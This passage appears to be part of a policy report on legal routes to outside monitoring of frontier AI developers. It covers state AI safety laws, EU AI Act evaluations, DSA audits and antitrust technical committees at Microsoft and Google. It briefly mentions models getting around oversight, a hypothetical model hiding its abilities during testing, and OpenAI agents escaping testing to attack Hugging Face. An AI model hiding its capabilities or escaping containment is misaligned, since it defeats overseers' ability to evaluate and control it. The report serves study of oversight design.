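- The Safety Advisory Group no longer has defined responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The new framework still mentions the group's recommendations.

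A watchdog would also find it harder to raise a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI now promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's capabilities, and its general section on mitigations does not tie a particular level of cyber capability to safeguards against misalignment. The watchdog would therefore have to argue that the mitigations were inappropriate, rather than that a specific one was missing.

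OpenAI's new framework may cover internal use too narrowly. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, "including" the risk that a model gets around oversight. The Preparedness Framework applies to models in internal use, but the new framework covers internal use only for the risk of a model getting around oversight, and only in some cases. An employee who used an unreleased model to help design a biological weapon would create a different kind of internal-use risk. Bonta could argue that the framework is incomplete, which SB 53 treats as a separate violation from failing to follow it. OpenAI might reply that the law only requires it to describe its approach, which the framework does.

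The Preparedness Framework still affects what OpenAI does. In the summer of 2026, the company paused some training and testing when its Astra model approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. But OpenAI had planned to add safeguards for Critical models to the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, it said it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. By September, it had designated Astra as Critical without adding the safeguards to the framework, according to Not For Private Gain. If the promise to add them first had been in the Frontier Governance Framework, the delay might have been grounds for a fine.

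SB 53 partly covers OpenAI's voluntary promises because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. If OpenAI publicly claimed to have followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, Bonta could seek a fine for the false statement, though he would have to overcome the good-faith exception.

### Fines, injunctions and monitors

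None of the three laws expressly allows a court to appoint a monitor after a violation. The only remedy they create for breaches of the safety rules is a fine. SB 53 allows injunctions only in cases about retaliation against whistleblowers. In such a case, a judge could order a developer to stop punishing an engineer who had reported a danger, but would have little reason to appoint an outsider to check the company's safety tests.

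All three laws also preserve remedies under other laws, and that may be how a monitor eventually arrives.

**California.** Attorney General Bonta could argue that breaking SB 53 is an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. He could then ask for an injunction, with a monitor to check compliance, as he might in his current case against OpenAI. OpenAI would probably object that the legislature chose fines as the only remedy. But while SB 53 lets only the attorney general recover its civil penalty, it does not state that the penalty is the sole remedy.

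Section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general seek an injunction against repeated or persistent illegality in business. In 2022, a judge hearing a case under that section appointed a former federal judge, Barbara Jones, to monitor the Trump Organization's finances before the trial, over the company's opposition. The case is a useful precedent because the judge appointed the monitor without a settlement. One late incident report from an AI developer would probably not count as repeated or persistent illegality, but ignoring its framework for months might.

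Illinois's consumer fraud law lets a court issue injunctions and even appoint a receiver. To get either remedy, the attorney general would have to prove a deceptive or unfair practice. An audit report could supply the evidence if it showed that the developer had misdescribed its safety work.

New York's regulators have some room to add requirements without a lawsuit. The New York State Senate's text of the law lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services write rules to carry it out and consider further reporting or publication duties. The office could perhaps require developers to submit more detail about incidents. A rule requiring every developer to admit an auditor would be much easier to challenge, because the legislature authorized requirements for additional information, not inspections. The department has placed monitors at banks, including Standard Chartered in 2012,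 but it did so under its banking powers.

### Federal bills and state law

Congress could make outside checks stronger, or replace the state laws with something weaker. As of early December 2026 it had passed none of the main proposals. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

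- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

Despite its name, the MONITOR Act is mainly about approving releases. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to continuous oversight, but its evaluators would work for the government, so they would resemble bank examiners more than independent monitors. A developer could not choose them or stop paying them. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit.

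Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released the draft Great American AI Act in early June. According to DLA Piper, it would have large developers hire independent verification organizations to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee those organizations. Licensing would address a weakness in Illinois, where a developer can hire any auditor that meets the law's general description. An organization that approved careless work could lose its license and therefore all its customers, but the licensing agency would need enough expertise to recognize careless work. Virginia has ordered a study of a similar system.

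In June, OpenAI also proposed a federal law that would build on the state laws and strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body (OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026)). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* describes the idea as "reverse federalism," in which Congress would adopt what the states have already passed, including SB 315. Such a law could extend the Illinois audit requirement nationwide. It could also keep the audit in its present form if Congress stopped states from demanding more, such as the unredacted report.

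A developer can comply with Illinois's SB 315 by following a federal law or standard that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if the law or standard requires independent third-party audits at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's. The government evaluators in the SAFE AI Act might not qualify, since they are not third parties. The licensed organizations in the Great American AI Act probably could. California and New York allow a similar substitution only for incident reporting.

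These clauses apply only if Congress leaves the state laws in place. If Congress expressly preempted them, Illinois would lose its audit requirement even if it refused to deem the federal rules equivalent. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so the Illinois requirement could disappear before audits begin in 2028.

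## European powers to send in outside experts

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can already send outside experts to test an AI developer's model without first proving a violation. This power comes from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and took effect on August 2, 2026. By early December the Commission had sent developers several rounds of questions but had not announced any model evaluations. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, will soon require yearly independent audits of ChatGPT.

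### Powers under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk." The act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

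The AI Office, a part of the Commission, can enforce these duties in several ways:

- It can request documents and information (Article 91).
- It can evaluate a model, with or without outside experts (Article 92).
- It can require a developer to comply with the act or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).
- The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm WSGR explained in WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) (Article 101).

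The Commission could fine a developer with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million. The same maximum applies to refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers as to breaking the act's main rules. Article 94 gives developers procedural rights, and they can challenge a fine in the EU's courts.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if a developer's answers are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, often after a warning from the scientific panel. The panel is a group of independent experts that supports the office. Before evaluating a model, the office must consult a board of representatives from the member states.

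Suppose a developer reports that its new model cannot break into well-defended networks, but the scientific panel suspects the model hid its ability during testing. The AI Office asks for the records and finds that the developer tested only a version with safeguards. The Commission could then appoint a security research group to repeat the tests without the safeguards. If the group found a serious danger, the Commission could require stronger safeguards or, in an extreme case, take the model off the European market.

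### What the experts may see

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets the rules on access. The Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer may not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

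These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI gave its embedded assessors in November, when the company decided whether to grant more access. The Commission can also make a developer turn off logging that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the tests, because a developer that could read the questions might train its next model to answer them well.

The access is mainly to the model, though. Articles 91 and 92 do not expressly let the Commission interview employees or search offices. An engineer who knows that a safety test was badly designed might never meet the experts, but could use the AI Office's whistleblower tool.

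The Commission chooses the experts from the scientific panel or through an open call or public procurement. The developer can object that an expert lacks independence or skill, but it cannot nominate anyone, so Neil Getnick's objection to company nominees does not apply. The act does not require the developer to pay for the experts, so the Commission presumably pays them.

Independent experts may be difficult to find because many of the groups that know how to test advanced models learned by working with the companies that build them. The Commission must consider any contracts a candidate has had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not automatically exclude candidates with such contracts.

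### How the Commission has used its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright and transparency.

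The Commission's tone hardened after the summer's attacks by AI agents. On September 11 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026).

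The Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterward. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office will have a legal ground for an evaluation. Three advocacy groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, have urged EU leaders to make sure the Commission follows up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

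The AI Office may have too few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Outside experts could add to that number, but officials would still have to choose them, define their task and judge their findings.

The attack on Hugging Face also leaves the Commission with the question of whether the act covers models that escape from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree. The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents were running on experimental models. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The Commission could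 argue that this duty would mean little if it began only on the release date. If that argument fails, the Commission's experts might be unable to examine a dangerous model until the developer offers it to the public.

### External evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement to hire an outside evaluator comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. The act itself does not require every developer to hire one. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. A company that has not signed must show compliance in another way.

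Signatories agree to test their models for systemic risk and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). These evaluators examine the model directly, while an Illinois auditor will mainly check whether the developer followed its own framework.

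A signatory can skip external evaluation in two situations. One is when the model is at least as safe as another model already shown to be safe. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, illustrates this with Anthropic's models. If the company showed that its largest model, Opus, was safe and applied similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and Haiku, it would have much less to do for those two. The exemption saves evaluators from repeating nearly identical work, but it relies on the developer to judge the models' similarity correctly.

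The other exception applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. A developer might create this shortage itself by offering too little time or unattractive terms. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed it with experts from 19 organizations in July. If the office published a list of high-scoring evaluators, a developer would find it harder to claim that none existed.

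The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and is free to reach its own conclusions. A single fee probably would not create financial dependence, but an evaluator that earned half its income from one developer would have trouble meeting the definition.

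The developer chooses the evaluator and decides what to do about the results. It must keep a detailed description of its evaluations for the AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The Commission cannot fine a company merely for not following a voluntary code, but a signatory that skipped an evaluation without a valid exception would have to explain how it still met its duties under the act.

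### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act covers online services rather than AI models. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, once the Commission designates them as very large. Under Article 37, these services must pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

The service chooses its auditor, subject to fairly detailed rules on independence. The auditor may not sell the service other work related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and may not audit the same service for more than ten years in a row. The service must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer its questions. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the service has a month to adopt the recommended changes or justify its refusal and describe an alternative.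 The service sends the full report to the Commission and publishes a version from which it may remove confidential material.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first chatbot to receive this status, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Earlier services had about a year after their duties began to complete a first audit, so ChatGPT's first audit would be due around January 2028.

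The audit may cover only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations never involve a web search. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Even then, the audit would concern harm the service could do to users and society, such as effects on minors, elections and public security. An auditor would have little reason to inspect an experimental model that OpenAI had never connected to ChatGPT.

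An AI product can also come under the act as part of a larger service. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation of X, already a very large platform, over sexually explicit images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Article 72 lets the Commission appoint its own outside experts and auditors to help monitor a very large service's compliance, so it does not have to rely on auditors the service chooses. The Commission can also order the service to provide access to its databases and algorithms. The experts could keep checking a service for as long as the Commission wanted, which makes this provision closer to an independent monitor than the AI Act's power to evaluate a model.

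### Skilled person reports in the United Kingdom

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, demand a report from a "skilled person" when it suspects a breach or wants to understand the risk of one. Ofcom can appoint the expert or make the company appoint someone Ofcom has nominated or approved. The company pays in either case, and the company and its staff must give the expert any help the expert reasonably needs.

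Ofcom could probably use this power to order a report on ChatGPT's search function, because the act covers services that search the web as well as services where users share content with one another. As Parliament passed it in 2023, the act did not cover a chatbot that only answered one user at a time without searching the web, unless it produced pornography. A skilled person would also examine whether a service meets its duties about harmful online content, not whether a developer can contain its experimental models.

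### One-time evaluations and continuing oversight

An AI Act evaluation or a skilled person report covers a particular question and then ends. The audit recurs every year while a service remains designated, but the auditor normally reviews a past period. None of these experts would necessarily be present when a developer decided to ignore a worrying test result.

| Question | AI Act evaluation | Code of Practice evaluation | Digital Services Act audit | UK skilled person report |
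|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | Insufficient answers or a possible systemic risk | A model with systemic risk, unless an exception applies | Designation as a very large service | A suspected breach, or a risk that Ofcom wants to understand |
| Who appoints the expert | The Commission | The developer | The service | Ofcom, or the company with Ofcom's approval |
| Who pays | Presumably the Commission | Usually the developer | The service | The company |
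| What the expert may see | The model, up to the access that employees have | What an adequate evaluation needs | Relevant data and premises | What the expert reasonably needs |
| What the expert can compel | Nothing alone; the Commission can fine a refusal of access and order changes | Nothing | Access, answers and a response to recommendations | Help from the company and its staff |
| Who reads the report | The Commission, with no duty to publish | The developer and, on request, the AI Office | The Commission and national regulator; the public sees an edited version | Ofcom |
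| How long it lasts | Until the evaluation ends | One evaluation, repeated as needed | Every year while designated | Until the report is complete |

The AI Act could still produce a longer-lasting monitor. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during talks with the AI Office, Article 93 lets the Commission make the offer binding. A developer with weak containment might promise to isolate its experimental models and let an outside expert check them for two years. That expert would resemble the monitoring trustees the Commission uses in competition cases. The article refers to measures that reduce a risk, so the Commission probably couldn't accept a promise of monitoring alone and would have to attach the expert to such a measure. If the developer then shut the expert out, the Commission could reopen proceedings that might end in a fine.

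The AI Office is also considering longer evaluations. On November 27 it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluations, the approach OpenAI is trying voluntarily. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks whether the evaluators' access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term, and on what grounds a developer could delay publication of the findings. The workshop will not create legal duties. But signatories of the Code promise to keep up with the best available methods for assessing risk, so the office could expect embedded evaluations from them if the practice becomes established.

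## Technical committees and trustees in competition cases

Google already has outside inspectors with legal authority to examine the business behind its Gemini chatbot. They sit on a technical committee that a federal judge created after finding that Google had illegally protected its monopoly in online search. They can interview staff, read internal documents and study source code, which is formally broader access than OpenAI gave its embedded assessors. But their job is to help Google's rivals compete and to keep shared data secure, so they have no mandate to assess whether Gemini is safe.

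### Microsoft's committee, 2002 to 2011

The model for Google's committee came from the US government's case against Microsoft, which had used illegal tactics to protect its Windows monopoly. In a settlement with the federal government and nine states, Microsoft agreed to let computer makers promote rival software and to tell other companies how to make their products work with Windows. Few lawyers could judge whether those technical disclosures were complete, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) provided for a committee of three experts in software design and programming.

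Microsoft and the plaintiffs each chose one member of the technical committee, and those two chose the third. Each side could reject the other's choice only for lack of expertise or a conflict of interest. Microsoft gave the members a permanent office at its headquarters and paid them on terms that the plaintiffs approved. To contest the amount of a bill, Microsoft had to prove to the court that it was unreasonable.

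The members could question any employee, copy documents, enter buildings and use the systems that employees used. They could also study Microsoft's source code under a confidentiality agreement. They reported to the plaintiffs every six months, and immediately if they suspected a breach.

The technical committee's members could not order Microsoft to change anything, and they could not speak publicly about their work. The plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court. The ban on using the findings as evidence may have made Microsoft's engineers more willing to speak frankly, but if informal talks failed, the plaintiffs would have had to build a case using their own inspection powers.

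Several other states refused to settle and asked for a special master, an official who would have helped the judge enforce the order. The judge rejected that request, eWeek reported. Her separate judgment for those states required a compliance committee of at least three directors who were not current or former employees, according to a board resolution published by Microsoft (2002). Microsoft therefore had both a committee of outside engineers and a committee of its own directors.

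The engineers' hardest task was to check Microsoft's documentation of its communications protocols, the rules that let Windows computers exchange information with servers. They tested whether an outside programmer could rely on the documentation by having test software written from it, and found many errors and gaps. In 2006 Microsoft began rewriting much of the material. The judgment was due to expire in 2007, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia extended it, largely because the documentation was so late. Its *Second Modified Final Judgment* (2009) was part of that process, and the last terms expired in May 2011.

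The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Designing the Technical Committee* (2026) considers the committee instrumental to the success of the Microsoft remedies. The case for this is strongest for the documentation, which outsiders could hardly have tested without technical staff and inside access. The judgment's effect on competition is less clear. When the judgment expired, the Justice Department credited it with helping cloud services and mobile devices emerge as alternatives to Windows, but they might have emerged anyway.

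### The annulled European trustee

In March 2004 the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million for abusing its dominant position. It also ordered the company to give makers of competing server software the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. Microsoft had to propose a way of monitoring its compliance that included an independent trustee paid by Microsoft. The Commission later chose Neil Barrett, a British computer scientist, from candidates Microsoft had nominated. Barrett reported that programmers could not use Microsoft's documentation for real work, and his findings helped the Commission justify a further fine of €280.5 million in 2006.

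In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), the EU's General Court, then called the Court of First Instance, upheld most of the Commission's 2004 decision. But it annulled the part about the trustee because the Commission had handed over powers that it was supposed to exercise itself.

The Commission could demand documents and inspect offices, and it could hire an expert to advise it. The trustee was much more independent. He could seek information from Microsoft's staff, files and source code without going through the Commission, on his own initiative or in response to a competitor's complaint. His job had no end date. The court held that the Commission could not make Microsoft give a private person investigative powers that the Commission had no authority to delegate.

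The court also rejected the order that Microsoft pay, because no EU law allowed the Commission to charge a company for checking whether it obeyed a decision. The court thought enforcement should not depend on the company's willingness or ability to pay. American judges and regulators usually do make the company pay, because charging a company that broke the law seems fairer than charging taxpayers.

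The ruling applies to trustees whom the Commission imposes on unwilling companies. Companies can still offer to accept one, and often do to win approval for a merger. In 2020, for example, Google offered ten-year commitments, monitored by a trustee, to win approval for its purchase of Fitbit. For AI models, EU legislators have since dealt with the delegation problem by expressly allowing the Commission to appoint experts under the AI Act.

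### Why the Google judgment covers Gemini

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had used exclusive distribution agreements to protect its monopolies in search and search advertising. By the time he decided on remedies, in September 2025, chatbots had become serious potential competitors to search engines. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued with the final judgment that December, explains that chatbots connected to search do a similar job to search engines in finding information. Mehta did not want Google to use its dominance in search to win the chatbot market.

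Google objected that generative AI was outside the markets in which it had broken the law. Mehta disagreed, relying partly on an earlier ruling in the Microsoft litigation. The parties then disputed which AI products the judgment should cover. The plaintiffs' definition would have included any product that uses generative AI, even features in Gmail and Google Photos unrelated to search. Google's definition would have covered little beyond Gemini and Google Assistant.

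Judge Mehta's definition covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide variety of topics from a broad range of public information. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) gives the Gemini app as an example. Google may not require phone makers to install Gemini in order to license its Play Store, and any deal in which Google pays for Gemini's placement must end within a year.

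The judgment also helps other AI developers. A company that the plaintiffs certify as a "qualified competitor" can get data from Google's search index, some data about users' searches, and search results to show its own users. Mehta mentioned OpenAI as a company that already competes with Google or intends to. Google does not have to share its algorithms or its finished language models with competitors.

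### What Google's committee may inspect and advise on

The committee has five members, who between them should cover fields such as software engineering, AI, economics and data security. Google, the Justice Department and a group of states led by Colorado each choose one. A majority of those three choose the other two, and the judge appoints all five. The Justice Department's choice is the chair. The members chosen by the parties serve for three years and the other two for 30 months, and all can be reappointed.

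Their inspection rights closely follow those in the Microsoft case, but cover algorithms as well as source code. They may also ask for reasonable access to any system that Google's staff can use. The judgment covers the parts of Google and its affiliates that oversee search, Chrome and related AI products, so it probably applies to at least some of the people responsible for Gemini.

The committee in the Google case advises on more than Microsoft's did. It recommends security standards for companies that receive Google's data and advises the plaintiffs on how Google should protect users' privacy before sharing that data. It also helps write the licenses under which competitors will use the data and search results. The plaintiffs make many of the decisions, but Google can ask the judge to review any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires.

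Google argued that the committee should supply technical knowledge rather than conduct broad investigations. Mehta replied that Microsoft's committee had many of the same functions. He also allowed the plaintiffs to use the Google committee's reports as evidence when enforcing the judgment, which the Microsoft plaintiffs could not do. Nobody may use the reports in any other case.

| Question | Microsoft's US committee | Microsoft's European trustee | Google's committee |
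|---|---|---|---|
| What triggered it | A settlement of a monopoly case | A Commission decision that Microsoft had abused its dominance | A judgment after a trial |
| Who appoints the overseer | The judge, from choices by each side and their first two nominees | The Commission, from Microsoft's candidates | The judge, from choices by the plaintiffs, Google and their first three nominees |
| Who pays | Microsoft | Microsoft, until the court annulled the requirement | Google |
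| What the overseer may see | Staff, documents, systems, premises and source code | Staff, documents, premises and source code | Staff, documents, systems, premises, source code and algorithms |
| What the overseer can compel | Access and information, but no changes | Access and information, but no changes | Access and information, but no changes |
| Who reads the reports | The plaintiffs, in confidence | The Commission | The plaintiffs, in confidence, and the judge in an enforcement dispute |
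| How long it lasts | Five years at first, with extensions to 2011 | No end date in the original decision | Until February 2032, unless the judge extends it or it ends early |

Google's committee reports every three months for the first three years and every six months after that. Members may not make public statements about their work. Only the committee, its staff, Google, the plaintiffs and the judge may see the information the committee gathers, unless the judge allows wider disclosure.

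### The members and the appeals

Judge Mehta appointed Tammy Savage, Gerry Campbell and John Abowd to the technical committee for the Google search remedies on January 21, 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). Savage, the Justice Department's choice for chair, is a former Microsoft general manager. Campbell has long experience in search, and Abowd is a Cornell professor (Shopifreaks' *DOJ names technical committee for Google search remedy*, 2026). Mehta later approved Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor, and CJ Saretto, a technology executive (Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*).

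Both sides have appealed. LegalTech Monitor's *Google, DOJ Appeal Remedies Decision as US Judge Hires Technical Committee* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington combined the appeals while the committee continued its work. Google filed a motion to suspend parts of the judgment but did not ask for the committee to pause, according to Tech Policy Press's *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*.

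MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that in July the enforcers asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. The court did not appear to have ruled by early December. The committee would lose its legal basis if the court overturned the monopoly finding, and it might have more restrictions to monitor if the enforcers won.

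### Inspecting an AI developer without a safety mandate

Suppose a rival chatbot maker complains that Google is pressuring a phone company to install Gemini. While investigating, the technical committee reads messages in which Google engineers worry that Gemini gave useful answers in a biological weapons test. The committee must tell the plaintiffs about the pressure on the phone company, because that pressure may breach the judgment, but it has no duty to report the test of Gemini and no authority to demand a better test.

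The members could perhaps mention the messages to the plaintiffs, who are allowed to see what the committee collects. The plaintiffs include the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. But an attorney general could not use the committee's report in a safety case and would have to demand the test records from Google in a separate investigation. Google would probably object that the state had misused confidential material from the search case.

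The committee will also have some authority over Google's competitors. A qualified competitor must meet its security standards and agree to regular audits of data security and privacy, so the committee could audit OpenAI if OpenAI became one. It would want to know who could reach the data from Google, and might reasonably ask whether an escaped AI agent could. That would be a check on one part of containment, but the committee would have no reason to ask about an experimental model kept well away from the data.

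Mehta could not easily have added model safety to the committee's job. An antitrust remedy has to address the harm to competition, and he rejected proposals that did not. In the September opinion, reproduced by Picker (2025) in *Antitrust*, he refused to make Google report its investments because the requirement had no connection to its illegal conduct. A duty to test Gemini for dangerous abilities would have been even further from the case. The remedies might also make AI developers compete harder, as intended, but some people who worry about AI safety think the companies are already moving too fast.

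### Expertise and access to code

Members of Microsoft's technical committee had to know software, and Google's also cover economics and privacy because data sharing raises questions about both. An AI developer's committee would need people who can design tests for dangerous abilities, secure a model against theft and recognize when a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. Three or five people could not do all of this themselves, so the right to hire staff at the company's expense would matter as much as the choice of members.

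Even a well-qualified committee can make a decision that others dispute. Google has another technical committee in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, over Android's app store. That committee accepted Google's plan to put competing app stores on a separate page from Play Store search results, and the two companies then took the dispute to the judge. MLex's *Google, Epic raise app store antitrust compliance dispute with US judge* (2026) quotes a statement calling the committee's grounds "inconsistent with the trial record." In an AI case, a developer could similarly cite a committee's approval to defend a weak safeguard, and the state would need enough expertise of its own to challenge it.

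Access to source code was valuable in the Microsoft case because the central question was how Windows worked. Code would reveal less at an AI developer, because a language model's behavior depends mainly on its weights, and nobody can simply read those to predict what the model will do. The Google judgment does not mention weights. Its clause on access to systems that employees can use might let the committee run Gemini, but Google could dispute what access is reasonable. A safety order should specify access to the weights and training records, and the right to run tests, as the European Commission's rules for evaluating models largely do.

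Negotiating the terms of access can also delay it. The judgment against Microsoft used the company's standard source code agreement, subject to the plaintiffs' approval, while the one against Google left the parties to negotiate a new agreement. Google sent its first draft on April 14, 2026, more than four months after the judgment, and the parties still had not signed an agreement on May 4, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026). A judge in an AI case could avoid this delay by attaching the agreement to the order.

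### Conflicts of interest

Microsoft's committee members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the year before their appointment, and they could not work for either for two years afterward. The Google judgment shortened these periods to six months and one year, and it lets the judge make exceptions. Both judgments also apply the limits to the committee's staff.

So many companies in the industry compete with Google that even a one-year restriction can rule out most of an expert's likely employers. The members asked the parties to clarify which companies counted as competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice's August *Joint Status Report* (2026) contains a proposed list that includes Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A departing staff member who wanted to join a possible competitor not on the list would have to notify the parties, who would have five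 business days to object.

A similar rule in an AI safety case would exclude most of the companies that hire people who know how to test advanced models, so some good candidates would refuse the job. Without the rule, a member might go easy on a possible future employer or take one developer's secrets to another. High pay would make the restriction easier to accept, but the parties in the Google case disagreed about pay. The plaintiffs wanted full-time members with salaries like those of senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google proposed part-time work at rates closer to those of its expert witnesses, PYMNTS reported.

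### How long a committee takes to start

The government sued Google in October 2020 and won its final judgment in December 2025. The judgment called for a full committee within 60 days, but the first three members did not fully begin work until March 30, 2026, after nearly three months of negotiation over their contracts, confidentiality and legal protection. They then had to form a legal entity, hire staff, set up secure computers and find the other two members.

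Some of the delay came from Google. On April 2 the plaintiffs sent Google the committee's request for advice about security standards and an interview with a knowledgeable employee. A month later Google had neither supplied the advice nor named the employee. But when the committee used its formal power on April 27 to demand documents about search licenses, Google began handing them over within four days. An AI safety committee would probably do better to make formal demands early than to rely on requests.

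Competitors were not expected to receive data or search results until late fall 2026 at the earliest. Mehta had allowed for a slow start by making the judgment last six years, and he expected setup to take one of them. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. If a court had ordered a committee for the company that day, and its members had taken as long to begin work as Google's did, they would have started in mid-November. By then OpenAI had changed its safeguards and let in assessors it had chosen itself.

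Disputes continued after the committee was complete. Google wanted to see confidential information that other companies had given the committee, so that it could challenge recommendations based on that information. May's *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee* (2026) reports that in June Mehta said Google deserved more information but was wary of a "battle royale" over the committee. Google has also complained that the enforcers' proposals go beyond Mehta's order (Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). In August the parties were still negotiating legal protection for the committee's staff.

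## Export control settlements and foreign investment agreements

In 2018 the US Commerce Department put a compliance team of its choosing inside ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, for ten years. ZTE accepted because the department had cut it off from American technology it could not do business without. AI developers also depend on controlled technology, mainly advanced chips, so a serious export violation could bring a similar overseer. The government committee that reviews foreign investments in sensitive American companies could also require a monitor at a developer that takes foreign money, even if the developer has broken no law.

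### Civil penalties and denial orders

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides when a company needs a license to export products, software or technical knowledge, based on the item, destination, recipient and intended use. BIS can fine a company through its own administrative process without proving that the company knew it was breaking the rules. The maximum fine is roughly $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Congress may raise it, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026).

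A denial order is a much greater threat because it bars a company from any part in exports of American goods, software or technology, including buying them from a supplier. BIS often suspends the order as part of a settlement, so the company can keep trading as long as it meets certain conditions. The arrangement resembles a deferred prosecution agreement, except that BIS can activate the order without persuading a judge or jury.

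### The ban on ZTE

ZTE spent years shipping American parts to Iran in violation of US sanctions and hiding the shipments from investigators. In March 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid the government about $892 million. BIS suspended a further $300 million fine and a seven-year denial order.

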